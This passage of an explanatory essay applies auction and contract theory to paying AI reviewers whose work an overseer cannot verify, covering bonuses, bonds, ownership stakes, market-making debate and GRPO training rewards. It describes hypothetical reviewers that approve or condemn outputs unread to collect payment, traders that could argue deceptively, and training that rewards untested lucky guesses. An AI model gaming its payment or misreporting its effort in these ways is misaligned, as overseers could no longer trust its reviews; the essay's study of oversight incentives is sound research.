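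If each reviewer could trade ten claims at that price, the relative cost of investigating would fall to 0.005 and the bound to about 0.25%. So the overseer can get a more accurate price by raising the stakes. But the informed reviewers' gains must come from someone else's losses, and if nobody else wants to trade at a loss, the overseer will have to provide the money.

### Many weak signals

Jackson's bidders can buy only one kind of signal. In *Information Aggregation in Auctions with Costly Information*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2023) let bidders choose from a menu of signals, and find that the price can sometimes reveal the value after all. In their model, an object is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and large numbers of bidders compete for large numbers of objects at a uniform price. The *accuracy* of a signal is how much more often it gives good news when the object is worth 1 than when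 it is worth 0. For example, a signal that gives good news about 80% of valuable objects and 20% of worthless ones has an accuracy of 0.6. If it costs 0.06, its cost-accuracy ratio is 0.1. As the auction grows, the price comes to reveal the value if and only if the lowest ratio on the menu is zero.

This follows because a signal in a large auction is worth roughly its accuracy times a measure of how far the price tends to be from the value. If that gap were large, more bidders would buy information and the gap would shrink. If it were too small, nobody would buy any. The measure therefore settles at the ratio of cost to accuracy. With a ratio of 0.1, the average price might be 0.2 for worthless objects and 0.8 for valuable ones.

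If the menu has only a few signals and each costs something, the lowest ratio of cost to accuracy is above zero and the price never becomes fully revealing. With an unlimited menu, the ratio can approach zero. Suppose a signal of accuracy *a* costs *a*². Its ratio is then *a*, so bidders can lower the ratio as far as they like by choosing weaker signals. Each bidder learns almost nothing, but there are so many bidders that the price becomes fully revealing.

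For reviewers, it matters whether an investigation can be split into small pieces that each take little effort. Checking a long list of citations can be split this way, because a reviewer can check one and stop. Testing a change to a large program may not be, because the reviewer has to read much of the surrounding code before the first test is useful. A smaller test does not reduce that initial reading, so hiring many reviewers to do a little each would not avoid it.

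Atakan and Ekmekci also find that the full set of bids reveals the value even when the price does not. The number of informed bidders grows without limit, but their share of the total becomes tiny, and the uninformed bids make the price just noisy enough that information is still worth buying. An overseer who receives every report can learn more than the price shows. Reducing the reports to a single score would discard information that reviewers had already worked to find.

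### When private and social incentives match

Because learning uses resources, bidders may have learned enough even when the price misses the value. *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2002) examines whether any set of rules can both lead participants to learn the socially right amount in secret and make the best use of what they learn. With private values, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payment does this. It charges each participant the loss that their presence imposes on everyone else, so each one's payoff equals their marginal contribution to total welfare. For a single object, this is the second-price auction, because the winner's presence deprives the second-highest bidder of the object.

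In the earlier example of two bidders with private values, one bidder's learning raised his expected profit and total surplus by the same amount. The two gains are always equal under this payment rule, because his payment depends on other people's values and he keeps the rest of the welfare gain.

Under the same principle, the overseer pays each reviewer the change in the overseer's payoff that the reviewer's report causes. In the worked example, the overseer accepts by default, so a report of "sound" changes nothing and earns nothing. A correct report of a flaw saves the overseer 100, so the reviewer receives 100. A false alarm makes the overseer reject a sound output worth 20, so the reviewer pays 20. Investigating earns the reviewer 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, which equals the value of information, at a cost of 1. Approving without investigating earns nothing, and reporting a flaw without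 investigating loses 8 on average.

The rule also leads the right number of reviewers to investigate. Suppose each reviewer that investigates catches 60% of flaws, never raises a false alarm, and misses flaws independently of the others. The first to investigate adds 6 to the overseer's expected payoff, the second adds 2.4 and the third adds 0.96. Since investigating costs 1, two reviewers should investigate. When two do, each earns money only for the flaws the other missed, an average of 2.4. A third would expect to earn 0.96, less than the cost of investigating, so it would stay out. Copies of the same model probably miss many of the same flaws, in which case the second would add less and the rule would pay it less.

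However, the rule works only if the overseer eventually learns the truth about every output, including those it rejected, and if reviewers can pay for false alarms. If limited liability keeps payments from falling below zero, a lone reviewer could collect 10 on average by flagging every output as bad without reading any, and the overseer would have no outputs to use.

### When bidders learn too much or too little

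Private and social incentives come apart when one bidder's information affects what the object is worth to others. Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, study this with a simple formula. Each bidder *i* can pay to learn a number *θᵢ*, and the object is worth

*θᵢ* + *α* × (the sum of the other bidders' *θ*s)

to that bidder. If *α* is 0, values are private. If *α* is 1, the object is worth the same to everyone. In between, values are *positively interdependent*, so good news for one bidder is also good news for the others, but less so. The object goes to the bidder with the highest *θ*. The winner pays what the object would be worth to them if their *θ* had only tied with the next highest, which extends the VCG payment to this setting.

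Suppose *α* = 0.5 and a bidder discovers a *θ* of 8, while the only rival has a *θ* of 6. The object is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to the bidder and 6 + 4 = 10 to the rival, so giving it to the bidder rather than the rival improves welfare by 1. But the bidder pays only 6 + 3 = 9 and makes a profit of 2. The payment cannot rise with the bidder's own report, because the bidder would then understate *θ*. The bidder therefore keeps the full benefit of a high *θ*, even though the rival would have enjoyed half of that benefit if given the object.

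In general, the social gain from learning is 1 − *α* times the private gain. When *α* is positive, at least as many bidders become informed as would be best for society, and often more. The gap grows with *α* and shrinks as more bidders become informed. When *α* is negative, so that one bidder's good news is bad news for the rest, too few learn. When *α* is 1, welfare does not depend on who gets the object, so by this measure all spending on information is wasteful.

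To prove that bidders as a group learn too much, Bergemann and colleagues need more than the comparison of individual incentives. Learning decisions must also be *strategic substitutes*, which means that each bidder gains less from learning when more of the others have learned. This holds in their main model, but they also construct a case where it fails. Two bidders with *α* = 0.5 have *θ*s spread evenly between −5 and 1, and the seller can keep the object if neither values it. If one bidder has not learned, that bidder's *θ* is −2 on average. The object is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 to the other bidder, who therefore has no reason to learn. If learning costs each bidder 0.01, it would be best for both to learn, and that is one equilibrium. Neither learning is another equilibrium, even though values are positively interdependent.

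With more complicated values, the result also needs a *no-crossing* condition, which means that what a third bidder learns must not change which of two others values the object more. If the condition fails, information that would help to choose between two rivals might be available only to a bidder who never wins, and that bidder has little reason to obtain it, however useful it would be.

A reviewer is in much the same position. Its findings help the overseer decide whether to accept an output that the reviewer will not own either way. The warning about excessive learning applies less well here, because the common value is the output's soundness, which the overseer needs to know.

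Jackson's paper makes a related point about objects whose value has both a private and a common part. If every object goes to the people with the highest private values, then what a bidder learns about the common part affects neither who wins nor, on average, what anyone pays, so nobody would buy that information.

### Charging bidders before they learn

VCG payments are expensive for whoever runs the mechanism, because participants keep their whole contribution to welfare. Ozbek (2025), in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, shows how a seller with private-value bidders can recover some of this money through a fee. Bidders first register a plan for learning and pay the fee, then carry out their plans and take part in a second-price auction. Since each bidder's gain from learning equals the gain in welfare, the seller can let bidders choose their own plans. The pattern of learning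 that maximises welfare is an equilibrium, and with the right fees the same mechanism also maximises the seller's profit.

There can also be worse equilibria. Suppose two reviewers would each catch every flaw in the worked example, one at a cost of 1 and the other at a cost of 5. If the higher-cost reviewer investigates, the lower-cost one would find nothing new, so it doesn't investigate. Neither reviewer would gain by changing its choice alone, although the overseer and reviewers together would be better off by 4 if the two reviewers swapped roles.

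With the lone reviewer of the worked example, the fee could be as high as 9, the reviewer's expected payment of 10 less its cost of 1. The overseer would then get 18 − 10 + 9 = 17, the entire surplus. This requires a reviewer that can pay the fee before it starts, which limited liability may rule out.

Ozbek first assumes that the seller can verify which plan each bidder carried out, then replaces that assumption with audits that succeed only some of the time. Suppose a bidder expects 10, before the fee, from a plan consistent with its report to the seller, and 12 from the best inconsistent plan. If a bidder caught by an audit is left with nothing, the audit must succeed with probability at least 2/12, or about 17%, to deter the inconsistent plan. If the seller can also impose a penalty of 8, the probability can fall to 2/20, or 10%.

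Without audits, the seller can charge only a flat fee, low enough for every type of bidder to accept. The seller may earn less, but bidders still have the right incentives to learn, because these come from the auction itself. This is the most encouraging auction result for an overseer who cannot verify effort, because the overseer does not need to monitor the investigation if the later payment reflects the reviewer's full contribution. However, most of a bidder's incentive comes from enjoying the object, while an overseer would have to create all of the reviewer's incentive through payments.

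In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, Ozbek (2026) finds that revenue and welfare no longer align when bidders know more at the start. In the 2025 model, the seller can check a bidder's initial estimate of the object's value against the registered plan, but in the 2026 model both that estimate and the cost of learning are private. A bidder who is optimistic about the object may therefore pretend to be pessimistic to get better terms, and the seller may want to discourage this by treating pessimistic bidders worse.

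In one example, each of two bidders values the object at 0 or 1. An optimistic bidder initially believes there is a 40% chance that it is worth 1, and a pessimistic bidder believes the chance is 20%. A cheap test is correct six times out of seven. If both take the test and the object always goes to whoever then values it more, the seller can earn no more than 0.372. The best rule earns 0.388, partly because the seller keeps the object when two pessimistic bidders both get bad news, even though either would still pay something for it. Letting some optimistic bidders skip the test, depending on the costs they report, adds about 0.0004.

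The seller also has a reason to order less learning than would be best for welfare. Bidders with low costs will admit it only if the seller lets them keep some profit, which makes learning more expensive for the seller. When costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, as in the example, the seller should treat each cost as twice its actual size. An overseer who does not know what investigation costs a reviewer has the same reason to order less of it.

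But the 2026 design assumes that bidders do exactly the learning the seller assigns and no other research, so it addresses a reviewer's hidden costs but not its hidden effort. Ozbek lists learning that the seller cannot enforce as a topic for future work.

### Markets for overseeing AI

Several proposals use markets to get accurate answers out of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), an early example, trains two models with opposing tasks. Given a question, the first model predicts what a human will believe at the end of the procedure. The second writes text meant to move the human's belief as far as possible from that prediction. The first model resembles a market maker, a dealer who quotes prices, and the second resembles a trader who arrives with news. Ideally, the prediction settles at a belief that no further argument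 would change.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version without the human. One copy of a model acts as the market maker and gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, the trader, writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the market maker then revises its judgement. They repeat this until the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or the market maker has given ten judgements. The researchers compared the accuracy of the final judgement with that of the first, using 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

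| Model family | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the five question sets. Individual results varied widely. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, while accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The largest open-weight GPT model did worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, in which models argue opposing sides, although debate sometimes brought larger gains over its own starting point.

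These results are weak evidence about markets themselves. The starting point is a single judgement, while the final answer draws on as many as ten, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Neither copy earns or pays anything, so this is not a real market. The experiment also does not charge the trader for finding things out, and the trader's task is to argue rather than to run tests. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a market would motivate investigation that takes effort.

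If the trader did have to pay for its investigation and earned money by moving the probability, the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox would return, because a market maker that was nearly always right would leave the trader too little to earn. The trader could also profit from moving the probability in the wrong direction, and a persuasive argument may take much less effort to produce than a real test. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that the trader's goal could lead to deceptive arguments, and their tests assume that both copies act in good faith.

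*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) starts from the difficulty of selling information. Buyers cannot judge information before they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. In an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, an AI agent reads the information on the buyer's behalf and decides whether to buy it. But the agent may lack context that would change its decision. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact would raise this to 40%, and a second fact would then lower it to 20%. A seller who knows both earns more by offering only the first, because the first fact seems more valuable alone.

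Their solution lets the agent use the market again before it buys, to find information about the information on offer. Another agent can do the same for that purchase, and so on to a fixed depth. Whatever the deeper agents buy remains available for the decisions above them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that uses only purchased information in the same way. They have also built a working server for such a market. They support the design with proofs and examples, but not with a trial of whether it improves decisions.

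They also state that this market is unsuitable when sellers must generate information at high cost rather than retrieve what they already know. That excludes most serious reviewing, because the reviewer does not know whether a program fails until it runs the program.

A different mechanism, proposed for training AI models, resembles the VCG rule for reviewers. Copies of one model add messages in turn. Each copy's reward is how much its message improves the evaluator's decision over the one the earlier messages supported, minus the price of the message. Because nobody knows the truth, the evaluator estimates each improvement at the end, using everything the copies have said. A misleading first message should then earn little, because another copy can profit by correcting it. In equilibrium, the first copy gives a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent.

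This mechanism does include costs, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example of how they can make it fail. Suppose a true message would improve the decision, a cheap reply would seem to refute it, and only evidence costing 100 could answer the reply. Nobody will pay for that evidence, so the first copy does not send the true message. A reviewer might likewise keep quiet about a real bug if the program's author could easily dismiss it and proving it would take days of tests. The two researchers hope to prove that the resulting loss never exceeds the cost of defending the true message, but have not done so. Even in this mechanism, the copies do not choose how hard to look for a flaw, because they all start with the same information and the price applies to the messages they send.

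## Why a reviewer is not a bidder

Hidden effort alone does not distinguish reviewers from bidders. In most of the auction models above, nobody sees how much a bidder learns and the seller pays nothing for it, yet bidders still study the object. The seller doesn't need to find out later what the object was worth.

Bidders study the object because the winner will own it. A company that overpays for a dry oil tract loses money even if nobody proves that the tract is dry. A reviewer that passes a faulty program does not have to use it, so the loss falls on the overseer.

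| Premise of the auction models | Bidder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The rules come before the learning | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody else sees the learning | Usually | Yes, if the overseer receives only the finished report |
| The learner pays for the learning | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| The learner's payoff depends on the truth | Yes, through owning the object | Only if the payment rule makes it depend on the truth |
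| The truth affects the payoff without anyone checking it | Yes | No |
| The learner can bear a loss | Usually | Often not |

A reviewer does not always pay for its own investigation. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, observe that AI providers usually charge by the token or by subscription rather than by results. Under token pricing, the overseer pays for the investigation, and the provider earns more from a longer investigation whether or not it is useful.

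Unlike a reviewer, a bidder can end up owning the object being evaluated. Payments in a second-price auction depend only on the bids, which are a kind of report, so without the object a bidder would have no reason to learn anything.

### Paying for the report alone

Suppose the payment depends only on which report the reviewer sends. Let *M* be the largest payment and *c* > 0 the cost of investigating. A reviewer that investigates before choosing a report keeps at most *M* − *c*, while one that sends the best-paid report without reading the output keeps *M*. The reviewer therefore never investigates, however large the payments are.

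If the overseer pays 2 for "sound" and 5 for "flawed", the reviewer will call every output flawed. If both reports pay the same, the reviewer has no reason to lie, but also no reason to investigate.

The same conclusion follows from a general result that Dütting and colleagues credit to Hermalin and Katz. A payment rule can induce an action only if no mixture of other actions produces the same pattern of observable results with less effort. In the running example, one output in ten is flawed, so a lazy reviewer can condemn one in ten at random and, with no effort, send the overseer the same mix of reports as a careful reviewer.

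Extra evidence does not help if it is unrelated to the truth about the output. A second AI model that reads only the report and scores how thorough it looks does not help either, because its score depends only on the report. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) calls the situation "hopeless" when the agent is the principal's only source of information about the truth.

The proof assumes that the reviewer maximizes payment minus cost, and that it can write the best-paid report without investigating. The second assumption fails if the report has to include, say, an input that crashes the program. But the overseer can run the program on that input, so the payment then depends on the program as well as the report.

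### The cheapest bonus

Now suppose the overseer can sometimes verify success. Without effort, the reviewer succeeds with probability *p*. Effort costs *c* and raises this probability by *Δ*. The overseer verifies a success with probability *s* and pays a bonus *b* only for verified successes. The reviewer expects:

- with effort: (*p* + *Δ*)*sb* − *c*
- without effort: *psb*

Effort is worthwhile if *sΔb* is at least *c*, so the cheapest bonus that induces it is

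*b* = *c*/(*sΔ*).

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives this formula for AI agents that work for one principal over a long period. The required bonus grows without limit as *s* approaches zero, and at *s* = 0 no bonus works.

In the running example, let success mean pointing out the actual flaw, so that condemning outputs at random earns nothing. Investigating costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.1. The bonus must be 10 if the overseer can verify every success, 20 if it can verify half of them, and 1,000 if it can verify one in a hundred.

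As *s* falls, the bonus grows but the average payment does not, although Su describes incentives without verification as unboundedly expensive. The average payment is *c*(*p* + *Δ*)/*Δ*, which does not contain *s*. In the example it is always 1, because the reviewer collects larger bonuses less often. But there may be nobody willing or able to pay the larger bonus. Su assumes that a principal never pays more than the task is worth. Catching a flaw saves the overseer 100, so under that assumption no bonus works when *s* is below 0.1.

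The average payment does depend on what counts as success. If the overseer pays for any correct verdict, a reviewer that always says "sound" succeeds 90% of the time. Effort still raises the chance of success by only 0.1, so the bonus must still be 10, but the overseer now pays it for every output, which uses up the whole value of the information. For a choice between working and not working, Dütting and colleagues give the general rule, which is to pay only for the result whose probability effort raises by the largest proportion. In their example with three levels of effort and possible rewards of 0, 1 and 7, the best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing otherwise. It leaves the principal with 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best contract that pays a fixed share of the reward.

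### When the check is wrong

Noise in the check raises the average payment as well as the prize. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies a principal who must pay an expert before the truth is known. For example, a firm might judge a consultant's forecast of long-term profits by early sales. The principal cannot charge the expert for mistakes. When there are two possible states and the evidence points to one or the other, the cheapest contracts pay only if the report matches the later evidence.

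In the running example, suppose the reviewer says only "sound" or "flawed", and the later evidence is equally accurate for sound and flawed outputs. The cheapest payments that make it investigate are:

| Accuracy of the later evidence | Payment for a matching "sound" | Payment for a matching "flawed" | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 11.39 | 3.05 |
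| 70% | 9.44 | 18.33 | 7.23 |
| 60% | 23.33 | 32.22 | 14.53 |

Even with perfect evidence, the overseer pays 2 for work that costs 1. The reviewer could earn 1 on average without investigating, by always saying "sound" or always saying "flawed", so investigating must leave it at least 1 after costs. Xia calls this extra payment a *rent*, because the reviewer could collect it while knowing nothing. The rent grows as the evidence gets worse, because a report made without investigating matches bad evidence more often. If the evidence is less than about 65% accurate, the overseer would pay more than the 10 that the information is worth.

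Xia proves that payments based on arbitrarily noisy evidence can induce any feasible investigation, provided the evidence reveals something about every state, but the cost may be arbitrarily high. Xia also compares checks, which is useful to an overseer choosing an audit. For example, suppose one check is right 70% of the time in both states, and another is right 50% of the time in one state and 80% in the other. Neither is better for every decision, but the first always induces effort at a lower cost.

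### Selling the reviewer the stake

The standard remedy in contract theory is to sell the agent the principal's whole payoff for a fixed price. Dütting and colleagues note that an agent with a 100% share chooses the action that maximises the total payoff minus the cost. A reviewer that owned the overseer's payoff would get 18 − 1 = 17 by investigating and 8 by approving without reading, so it would investigate.

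The reviewer would pay up to 17 for this stake, and the overseer would accept anything above the 8 it can earn alone. A second-price auction can set the price. If investigating costs one reviewer 1 and another 3, they bid 17 and 15. The first wins, pays 15 and keeps 2. The overseer doesn't have to observe effort or know anyone's costs, because the winner is now like a bidder who owns the object. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) also deals with hidden research costs, and combines an auction for choosing the expert with payments that reward honest reports.

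Here the reviewers bid first and investigate afterwards, so the loser wastes no effort. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Contract Design*, study the opposite order. Each bidder secretly invests in quality before the auction and loses the investment if someone else wins. The auctioneer pays the winner a reward proportional to the quality that later appears. As the number of bidders grows, the best reward for the auctioneer approaches the full value the auctioneer places on quality. The reward costs money, but bidders who expect it bid more. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions with independent private types, and requires the auctioneer to measure the winner's quality.

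Ownership has another advantage when the overseer always follows the reviewer's advice. If the overseer rejects an output, it may never learn whether the output was sound. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring of predictions fails in this case, because the advice determines which outcome anyone observes. Unlike the VCG-style payment described earlier, an owner's payoff avoids this problem, since a rejected output yields 0 whether or not it was sound.

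Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that in this setting, the payment rules that reward the best recommendation are those that give or sell the expert shares in the principal's project. Adding a reward for accurate predictions can make the recommendation worse. For example, a reviewer might reject a promising output because rejecting it gives a payoff of exactly 0, which is easy to predict.

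A partial share weakens the incentive to investigate. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a principal should offer when it knows nothing about the expert's costs or sources. With one expert, a half share minimises the largest possible shortfall from the ideal result. In the example, the overseer gets 8 unaided. If the reviewer receives half of the gain over that, it gets 5 on average and the overseer keeps 13. But if investigating cost 6, the reviewer would refuse, even though the information would be worth 10.

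### Warranties and bonds

A reviewer can also take on part of the risk without buying the whole stake. Under a *warranty*, it promises to pay for the harm if a flaw turns up in an output it passed. If the warranty covers only missed flaws and the fee is the same for every report, the reviewer's safest course is to reject everything. It then never has to pay for harm, but the overseer loses every sound output.

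A *bond* is money that the reviewer deposits in advance and loses if someone proves the reviewer wrong. The bond can be much smaller than the harm from a missed flaw. A reviewer that approves outputs unread loses the bond one time in ten, so a bond of 10 makes it worth spending 1 to investigate, even though a missed flaw costs the overseer 100. A further bond of 1.11, which the reviewer loses for rejecting a sound output, removes the gain from rejecting outputs unread.

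With these bonds, the overseer needs to pay a fee of only 1, compared with an average of 2 when it uses bonuses alone. The incentive is the same size, but a lazy reviewer now loses its own money instead of missing a bonus. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove more generally that an overseer can obtain almost any investigation for what it would cost if effort were visible, as long as the truth comes out, the reviewer is indifferent to risk, and penalties can be as large as necessary.

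### Where ownership fails

Limited liability is the most direct obstacle. A reviewer with only 5 to lose saves 0.5 on average by investigating, which is less than the 1 that the work costs. If it has nothing to lose, no share of the overseer's payoff will motivate it to investigate, as the earlier example with a payment floor of zero showed. Oesterheld and Conitzer make an exception for cases where the principal can always opt out and receive a payoff of 0. An overseer can opt out by rejecting an output, but not after accepting a flawed one.

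The overseer can keep the payments from falling below zero by adding an amount that depends on whether the output is flawed but not on what the reviewer reports. For instance, it could give the reviewer a 10% share and add 10 whenever the output proves flawed. The reviewer would then receive 2 for passing a sound output, 10 for condemning a flawed one and nothing for a mistake. It would be just willing to investigate, at an average payment of 2.8. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) examines contracts that combine a share with such a transfer, for agents who both investigate and make the decision.

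A sale can also fail if the reviewer can leave after investigating. Suppose the reviewer agrees to pay 17 for the stake, but only once it has finished investigating. If it finds a flaw, the stake is worth nothing, so the reviewer leaves without paying. The overseer can treat this as a sign to reject, but collects 17 only nine times out of ten, an average of 15.3. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a simple sale generally fails when the reviewer can leave, though other payments can still work. The bonds above are one example, because a reviewer that has investigated earns its fee of 1 whatever it finds.

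Risk aversion makes any stake more expensive. If the reviewer catches only 60% of flaws when it investigates, it must post a bond of about 16.7 to make the work worthwhile, and it will still lose that bond on 4% of outputs. The fee has to cover these losses, and a risk-averse reviewer will want extra for bearing the risk. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that with a risk-averse agent, any investigation that leaves some doubt costs more than it would if effort were visible. A company that runs many reviews can average out independent losses, but not losses from a blind spot that makes its model miss the same flaw in thousands of programs.

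Very large harms exceed what any reviewer can pay. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a hidden flaw that would do 1 million of damage, and looking for it costs 50. On average, the search is worth 1,000, but a reviewer that can lose at most 10,000 saves only 10 by searching, so it doesn't search.

Ownership also depends on later discovering the flaws in accepted outputs. Suppose only a fraction *s* of these flaws are ever discovered, and the other flawed outputs are recorded as successes. A reviewer that owns the recorded payoff then expects 20 − 12*s* from approving everything unread, and 17 from investigating and rejecting the flawed outputs. If fewer than a quarter of the flaws are discovered, it approves everything. If fewer than a sixth are, it would approve an output even after finding a flaw in it.

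### Letting the operator post the bond

An AI system usually has no money of its own, but its *operator*, the company that runs it, may have plenty. The operator could deposit the bond and lose it when its reviewer makes a mistake. Limited liability is then no obstacle for ordinary work, because a software company can easily put 10 at risk to sell a review that costs it 1.

The bond motivates the operator, who must still get the AI system to investigate. Unlike the overseer, the operator can read the logs, change the instructions, train the model and decide how much compute to provide. Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 checkable tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave the models more resources when a task needed them raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is consistent with holding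 the operator responsible, since the operator controls those resources, but Su did not test bonds.

An operator might buy insurance against larger losses, but that market was shrinking in 2026. Jergler reported in August that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks (*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause confusion (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

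Insurers may be excluding AI harms because they lack the data to set a price, so the exclusions don't prove that these harms are uninsurable. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply such data, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI cover faster than they were adding it. Insurance would also weaken the bond, because an operator with full cover and a fixed premium loses nothing when its reviewer misses a flaw. The insurer would then have to judge how carefully the reviewer works, which is the overseer's original problem.

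Someone must also prove the error before the operator loses its bond. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol in which an AI agent deposits a bond with its work and anyone can win the bond by showing that the work is wrong. Other agents, with bonds of their own, judge the dispute. A challenger finds it worthwhile to look if

*B* > *F*/*Pₑ*,

where *B* is the bond, *F* the cost of a challenge and *Pₑ* the estimated chance of an error. If a challenge costs 1 and one output in ten is flawed, the bond must exceed 10. Shi and Joo limit the protocol to tasks whose errors challengers can demonstrate at reasonable cost.

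Shi and Joo argue that a large enough bond makes correct work the only rational choice. But the bond has to grow as the work improves, because challengers find fewer errors. If one output in a hundred is flawed, the bond must exceed 100 times the cost of checking an output, and if one in a thousand is, it must exceed 1,000 times that cost. With any fixed bond, challengers stop looking before errors disappear, much as traders stop doing research when prices already reflect what they would learn. Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may think errors too unlikely to be worth looking for, and suggest funding some of them to investigate regardless of expected profit. A challenger funded this way is a reviewer on a flat fee, and nobody can tell whether it has investigated.

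## What payment and cost mean for an AI reviewer

The bonuses, shares and bonds described so far are designed for one party that does the work, bears its cost and receives the payment. With an AI reviewer, different parties can fill these roles, and some roles may be left empty. The overseer may pay a company that runs reviews, reward a model during training, or promise a trained model something in its instructions.

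| | Company that sells reviews | Model in training | Deployed model with a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the compute cost | The company | The developer | The operator or its customer |
| Who gains from the payment | The company | Nobody; the reward changes the model | Usually nobody |
| Freedom to decline | Yes | No | It can refuse a task but not bargain |
| Limit on losses | The company's assets | None | It has nothing to lose |
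| Attitude to risk | Near neutral for small, independent losses | Neutral in principle, since training raises average reward | Unknown |
| Knowledge of the rule | From the contract | Only through its effects | From text that nothing enforces |

### A company that sells reviews

Contract theory fits the company best, because the company buys the compute, keeps what is left of the fee and turns down unprofitable work. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, give figures for a simple hypothetical business of this kind, which earns $0.25 for each right answer and pays for the model. They ran 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles.

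Every model would have made a profit. GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of the answers right and would have earned $3.92 per 20 attempts after costs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right and cost $0.03 per 20 attempts, which leaves about $3.87, so GPT-5.4 would earn the operator 5 cents more. The cheaper model would be more profitable if the price fell below about 20 cents per right answer, and it would always be more profitable under a flat fee for any answer. The payment therefore affects the quality of the work through the operator's choice of model, even if neither model has information about the payment.

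### Reward as a payment rule

In training, a developer has the model attempt many reviews, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer pays for the compute but doesn't pay the reward to anyone. This removes some of the obstacles described earlier. Limited liability no longer matters, because a developer can set a reward of −100 as easily as one of 100. The extra payment that a reviewer could collect without knowing anything no longer costs the developer money. Proper scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, can also serve as training rewards.

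A company can respond to a new bonus on the day it is announced, but a model in training does not read the reward rule and work out how to respond. Training reinforces what the model already sometimes does, so a reviewer must sometimes investigate before training can reinforce investigation. Suppose a reviewer investigates in one attempt out of 100 and makes 12 attempts at each output. Only about 11% of these groups of 12 contain any investigation. If one output in ten is flawed, about one group in 90 contains an investigation that could have changed the verdict, and training depends on such groups. Developers can speed this up with instructions. In the astrophysics test described earlier, long directions led a reviewer to write and run programs, and training could then reinforce that habit.

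The cost of effort enters the reward as a penalty. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common form, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts *β* times the length of the response. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves that when tool use is penalized, answering directly earns more on average if the tools improve accuracy by less than their scaled cost. This is close to the condition for the cheapest bonus, with the penalty in place of the reviewer's own cost.

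Length is only a rough measure of effort, though. Chang and colleagues found that, in four reasoning models, nearly 45% of the reasoning on mathematics problems came after the model had settled on its answer, mostly as repeated checks that changed nothing. When they penalised only this later part, one small model's responses became 52.8% shorter and its accuracy rose by 16.3%, perhaps partly because fewer responses hit the length limit before giving an answer.

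### Why the size of the bonus does not matter

Many developers train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If *r* is an attempt's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, then the attempt's *advantage* is

(*r* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ViRA* that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged.

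For example, suppose a reviewer makes four attempts at a flawed program. A right verdict earns 1, and running tests costs 0.2.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with all rewards multiplied by 10, plus 5 | Advantage with 10 for a right verdict and the same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds the flaw | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Tests and misses the flaw | −0.2 | −1.18 | −1.18 | −1.02 |
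| Says "flawed" without testing | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Says "sound" without testing | 0 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.98 |

Adding a fixed fee of 5 has no effect, and neither does multiplying both the reward for accuracy and the penalty by ten. Raising only the reward does have an effect, because it changes the ratio of reward to penalty from 5 to 50. The lucky guess's advantage then exceeds the successful test's by only 0.04, down from 0.39.

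### How a tiny penalty can remove investigation

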